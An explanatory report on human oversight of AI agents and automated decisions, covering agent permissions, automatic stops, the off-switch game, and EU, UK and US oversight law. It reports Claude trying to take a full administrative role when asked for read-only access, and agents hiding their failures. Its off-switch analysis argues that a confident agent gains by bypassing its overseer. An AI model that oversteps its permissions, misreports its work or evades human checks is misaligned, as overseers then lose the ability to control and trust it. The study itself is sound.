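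Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do even when nobody is watching it. IMDA distinguishes agents that can use only a sandbox from those that can reach an organisation's own systems or outside services. It also distinguishes permission to read data from permission to change it. An agent that can only read billing records can't delete them, however badly it misunderstands its task. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check caught this, but the check wouldn't have been needed if Claude had lacked the power to grant that role. Such a limit resembles the hardware interlocks missing from the Therac-25.

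Permissions reduce an agent's performance, because it can't finish a task that needs a tool its designers didn't foresee. Users who encounter this problem may widen the permissions too far, as with the "python" rule. Agents that operate a whole computer through its screen are especially hard to restrict, since they can do almost anything a person at the keyboard could.

Review after the fact interrupts nobody, but the harm continues until someone discovers it. If an agent wrongly changes 50 customer records an hour, a daily review would find up to 1,200 wrong records and a weekly review up to 8,400. If the agent has leaked the records, a backup won't help, and customers can't protect themselves until the organisation tells them, so the total delay includes the time to notify them as well as the time to discover the problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures,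 so reviewers should read the log of what the agent did and not just its own summary.

An automatic stop can shorten the delay. If the automated check blocks three of Claude Code's actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval. Like a trading kill switch, this doesn't require anyone to diagnose the problem first. An organisation can also act on all its agents at once, for example by having an administrator turn off Claude Code's automatic mode for everyone.

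These safeguards work better together than alone. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an agent that works freely on low-risk actions inside a bounded environment and stops for review before higher-risk ones. This seems the most sensible arrangement on current evidence, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a comparison of all four approaches on the same tasks. Trębacz and colleagues found that people could mislead their automated reviewer, which also does not check actions inside the sandbox. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

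Organisations then need to find out whether the people at the checkpoints are paying attention. In May 2026, IMDA added advice to monitor how often people override agents and how long they take to respond. A falling override rate could mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewers are tired. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them can help distinguish the two. However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and an employer could use the data to judge staff performance.

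### The off-switch game

Checkpoints and stop buttons depend on the agent waiting for an answer and accepting it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple mathematical model to work out when an agent has a reason to do so. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even without a built-in desire to survive, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

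In the game, the agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person allow or stop it. Its aim is to benefit the person, but it isn't certain what the person wants. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The agent's options have these average values:

- Acting immediately gives 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off gives 0.
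- Deferring to an informed person who never errs gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6, because the person allows the action only when it is good.
- Deferring to a person who makes the wrong choice 30% of the time gives 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = +1.8.

Deferring is the best option even with the less reliable person. It stops being better than switching off when the person errs more than about 43% of the time. The result also depends on how confident the agent is:

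| Agent's estimate that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −8 | 0 | +4 | −0.8 |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | +6 | +1.8 |
| 80% | +4 | 0 | +8 | +4.4 |
| 90% | +7 | 0 | +9 | +5.7 |
| 100% | +10 | 0 | +10 | +7 |

Deferring to a person who never errs is never worse than the other options, because the person's choice gives the agent useful information. If the person errs 30% of the time, deferring is best only when the agent's estimate is between about 46% and 82%. An agent that is certain the action is worth +10 expects to lose three points by deferring to this person, so it expects to do better by bypassing them. Bypassing a person can be reasonable. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

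Approval fatigue weakens the agent's reason to defer. Suppose the person allows every good action but, like Anthropic's testers, stops only about 14% of the bad ones. At the original odds, deferring is then worth 6 − 0.4 × 0.86 × 20, or about −0.9, so the agent would do better to switch itself off than to defer.

The model assumes that the agent aims to benefit the person, that the person knows whether the action is good, and that the agent does exactly what it proposed. It also assumes that asking has no downside and that there is just one decision, whereas a real agent may ask hundreds of times and tire the person out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who errs mainly when little is at stake, which is a more favorable assumption than a flat 30% error rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and errors, and describes the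 original assumptions about both as typically unrealistic.

An agent with the right aim may still be confident and wrong. Suppose it is certain that deleting a set of files is beneficial, but the files are the only copy of a customer's records. Its certainty gives it a reason to avoid the person who could stop it. Uncertainty about what people want would give it a reason to accept an override, but that doesn't help when the agent is wrong without being uncertain. Permissions that block the deletion still work in that case, provided the agent can't change them.

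## What do laws require, and who is blamed when oversight fails?

Many laws require a person to be involved at some stage of an automated decision, especially when it affects someone's job, loan or health. The laws differ in what that person must do, and they rarely require proof that the person improves the decisions.

### Decisions a machine may not make alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An automatic refusal of an online credit application is one example. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest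 the decision.

In the SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made it harder for a bank to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "refuse" whenever a program recommends it. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, she asked the company what data it held about her. SCHUFA gave her the score but, citing trade secrecy, would not say which factors went into it or how much each one counted. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

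The CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains.

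The judgment gives no figure for how much reliance is too much, and agreement rates alone can't show whether people rely on a system too much. The EDPS mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have stopped thinking for themselves, or the system may usually be right. To find out, the police could have officers judge a random sample of cases before they see the recommendation. If their judgments match it 94% of the time, seeing the recommendation changes few decisions, but if they match it only 70% of the time, it changes about one in four.

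Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine for Uber to a breach of Article 22. Uber had built the system itself. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, points out that Article 22, unlike the EU's newer AI Act, doesn't divide duties between developers and users.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), when it left the EU. In 2025, the UK Parliament passed an act replacing its Article 22 with more permissive rules. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated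 decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

The new law also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains this test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A person should review the decision, be able to influence the outcome, and have the authority to change it. They should also understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind the decision. This has to happen for every decision before the organisation applies it. Spot checks are not enough, because they would leave some people's cases unchecked. Having designed the system doesn't count as involvement either.

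Many employers seem to fail this test. The regulator's report on recruitment, ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, found that most employers believed their software only supported human decisions, while the evidence suggested that it was making some of them. In the report's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but looks properly at the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button to reject the candidates.

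Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the tool marks 100 green and 900 red. At ten minutes each, reviewing the green candidates takes about 17 hours, and properly reviewing the red ones would take another 150. The employer can legally avoid those 150 hours by admitting that the rejections are automated and offering the required safeguards. If 5% of the rejected candidates contest the decision, their reviews take seven and a half hours. This is more honest than having someone glance at each rejection, and probably more useful, because some of the candidates who contest will know something the tool missed. But candidates who don't know why the tool rejected them may not bother to contest the decision.

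The same test applies to systems that abstain. If a program decides the clear cases alone and refers the rest to a person, only the referred cases have meaningful human involvement, so the organisation needs the safeguards for the cases the program decides.

These details may still change. The consultation on the draft guidance closed in May 2026, and a code that courts must take into account is not expected before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The regulator is also collecting evidence on AI agents for that code. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the regulator expects an agent's autonomy to be a "deliberate" design choice, with permissions and approval thresholds that match the risk.

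### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The GDPR regulates decisions about people, while the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products. Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and education. Article 13 requires a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, to give instructions to the organisations that use it, called deployers. The instructions must describe the system's limitations, including its intended purpose, its accuracy in tests, and known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm.

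Providers have to declare operating limits, but they can't declare blind spots they don't know about. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) notes that many hiring tools are built on another company's language model, and that the tool's provider may not get enough technical information about that model to describe its limits. The employer then knows even less. Even without the model developer's help, the provider can find some limits by testing the finished tool on its own sample of applications.

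Article 14 lists what a provider must enable human overseers to do. The hiring examples below are invented.

| The overseer must be able to | In a hiring tool | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits | She knows that it was tested only on CVs in English | She can't tell which CVs a candidate had machine-translated |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She has read a warning about trusting scores too much | The warning doesn't change how she works |
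| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 70 is not a 70% chance of success | The screen still lists the highest scores first |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | She can shortlist a candidate with a low score | She has to process 200 candidates a day |
| Stop the system safely | She can pause all scoring | Nobody has told her that the scores have drifted |

Article 26 also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article generally requires a person to review every case or the system to refuse doubtful ones.

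The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration or border control, which are some of the main uses of the technology.

The word "separately" is important. The EDPS describes two versions of the four-eyes principle. In one, the second person reviews the first person's decision. In the other, each judges the case without knowing the other's answer, so the first can't influence the second. The students in Skitka's two-person crews worked side by side, so their results don't show how well two independent reviewers would do. Even independent reviewers look at the same photograph, though, and a close lookalike may fool both.

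These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reported that month. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028.

### Can anyone enforce a duty about automation bias?

Article 14 of the AI Act appears to be the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias, according to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They doubt that the article will be easy to enforce, partly because it places the duty on the provider, while the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace. The provider controls the screen layout and instructions, but not the overseer's workload or fatigue. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, since Article 26 makes them responsible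 for training and support.

The article also leaves unclear what the provider has to achieve. It requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, and a provider could claim that a paragraph in the manual does this. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading. They argue that because the same article demands effective oversight, a provider has to check whether its measures work. The experiments give a practical reason to check, since telling Skitka's students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce their errors.

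Proving a violation would be hard even on the stricter reading, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision rarely shows that the person relied too much on the machine. Repeating the decision as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and use time stamps to check how long each review took.

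Sometimes it isn't clear which decision was wrong. Suppose a provider considers its hiring tool fair if it selects women at a rate at least 80% of the rate for men. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. An overseer who accepts this result may have trusted the tool too much, or may have reasonably decided that a difference of one candidate in such a small group proves nothing. And EU discrimination law doesn't automatically apply the provider's threshold.

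Automation bias is much easier to measure in a group than to prove in a single case. Suppose recruiters in a test reject 25% of qualified candidates when they work alone, and 40% when a tool wrongly gives those candidates low scores. A large enough test would leave little doubt that the low scores caused the 15-point increase. But recruiters would have rejected 25 of every 40 rejected candidates anyway, assuming that a low score never leads them to accept someone they would otherwise reject. The chance that the score caused a particular rejection is therefore 15 in 40, or about 38%. A court that asks whether the score more likely than not caused the rejection would have to reject every individual claim, even though the tool caused recruiters to reject 15 more of every 100 qualified candidates.

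A regulator could avoid this problem by testing the whole arrangement instead of judging single decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier call such testing a possible "gold standard", but because of its cost they doubt that lawmakers will require it for every high-risk system. They propose, more modestly, that the technical standards accompanying the act refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies.

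The duty could also lead a cautious provider to encourage overseers to overrule the system more often, because Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite error of rejecting correct advice. If the system is accurate, the extra overrides can easily add more errors than they remove.

A provider can avoid the oversight duty by deciding for itself that a hiring or credit tool is not high-risk, for example because the tool isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. But automation bias can let a tool influence people even if its designers meant it only as support. Complying with the AI Act also does not guarantee compliance with the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an overseer can meet every requirement of Article 14 and still rely on a score so heavily that the score itself counts as a decision under the SCHUFA judgment.

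### Firing, health insurance and weapons

In September 2026, California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. As with the red candidates in the ICO's case study, the ban's effect depends largely on what counts as "alone". A manager who confirms a dismissal after a few seconds has taken part in the decision but given the worker little extra protection.

American rules on health insurance are more specific about who must decide. Since January 2025, a California law has barred software from denying, delaying or changing care as medically unnecessary. Only a doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue may make those decisions. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, require a qualified health professional to review a medical denial before the plan issues it.

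These rules restrict refusals but let software approve treatment. This deliberate limit is well chosen because a wrong refusal can harm a patient, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. It also leaves reviewers more time for the cases that need it.

However, a doctor can rubber-stamp refusals as easily as a hiring manager can. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a program to help deny over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Requiring reviewers to have a professional qualification doesn't prevent rubber-stamping, but a regulator could detect it from the time stamps on their decisions.

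The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, gives the people in charge more freedom than the ICO's test, which requires a person to consider each case. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. American officials have explained that the judgment can concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a commander may exercise it well before the weapon selects a target.

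The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. This limit may protect people better than a hurried approval, since the Patriot crews had less than a minute to decide and no good second source of information. But it depends on the commander knowing what the weapon is likely to encounter.

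### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examines 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, so the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable without fixing them. When a risk score is criticized, the agency using it can reply that an official makes the final decision. The debate then shifts from the score's quality to whether anyone is supervising it.

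Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

His first claim is too strong if it means oversight never works. The hotline staff in Allegheny County corrected some serious errors in the scores they were given, and people in experiments improved on an AI's results when they were better than it at the task. But these differences between workplaces support his proposal, because an agency can't know which kind it has without testing.

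Testing staff once before launch may not be enough, because those who pass may fail the same test a year later. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious mistakes. He recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure, because oversight can otherwise become "procedural theater".

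Green's proposal would also delay useful systems, and officials who decide without them make mistakes too. An agency might reasonably object that it never had to prove its caseworkers made good decisions. A fair test would compare the old process with the new one, including its overseers, without requiring the overseers to catch every mistake.

Another reply is that human involvement has purposes besides accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to a person who can respond, and the GDPR protects that by letting people give their view and contest a decision. This reason for having overseers stands despite evidence that they miss errors, but because of that evidence, an agency shouldn't present a chance to be heard as a guarantee against mistakes.

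The EDPS accepts much of Green's diagnosis. It warns that organisations may use oversight to justify defective systems, citing IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe cancer treatments while its makers relied on doctors to catch the errors. The EDPS still considers oversight useful as one safeguard among several, provided that the overseer has a way to intervene, enough information, real authority and suitable intentions. It proposes that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding by itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

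The EDPS also presents Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", under which organisations would justify each system in writing, rotate overseers and publish tests of how well the oversight works. Green wants something similar, but with democratic approval as well. The EDPS paper is not legally binding, however, and says that it offers no interpretation of the law.

### The moral crumple zone

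When an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame even if they had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares that person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the crash of Air France 447, where much of the early attention went to the pilots' mistakes.

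The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits the pattern fairly well. An Uber test car was driving itself at night while a safety driver, whose job was to take over if necessary, watched a television show on her phone. US accident investigators found that the car had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her and did not brake in time. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. It had also stopped putting a second employee in each car and did too little to keep the remaining one attentive.

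Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She could have watched the road, and investigators named her distraction as the immediate cause of the crash. But Uber had given one person a monitoring job that people are known to do badly, and only she received a criminal penalty.

The person closest to a failure isn't always the one blamed. A French court convicted Air France and Airbus over the crash of Flight 447, though almost 17 years later. Fines under the GDPR and the AI Act also generally fall on organisations, not on the employee who approved the decision.

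A rule that requires a human decision also creates a record of who made it. The ICO tells organisations to document how a person was involved. If the log shows that a manager spent five seconds on each rejected candidate, a regulator can use the log against the employer, but the employer can also use it to discipline the manager. The log should therefore include how many cases the employer assigned to the manager and how much time it allowed for them.

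The EDPS wants investigators to ask why the arrangement let an error through, as well as why the operator didn't stop it. If a controller misses a critical alert, for example, investigators should ask why nobody had kept the number of alerts manageable. The same question applies to Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients automated debt notices between 2016 and 2019. The EDPS discusses it separately as a case of overseers with the wrong incentives. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but managers set targets for how many to issue, and many employees processed them without proper review. More conscientious staff might have helped a little, but they would have faced the same targets.

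The EDPS conditions for effective oversight could also help divide the blame. If a condition was missing, whoever should have provided it would be responsible for the result. Boeing did not tell the first 737 MAX crew about MCAS, so Boeing would be mainly to blame for the crew's failure to diagnose it. A hospital that gives a radiologist 20 seconds per scan would be responsible for errors she could have found in two minutes. The driver in Tempe could have seen the road and used the brake, so she would be partly to blame, but so would Uber, for relying on one person's attention.
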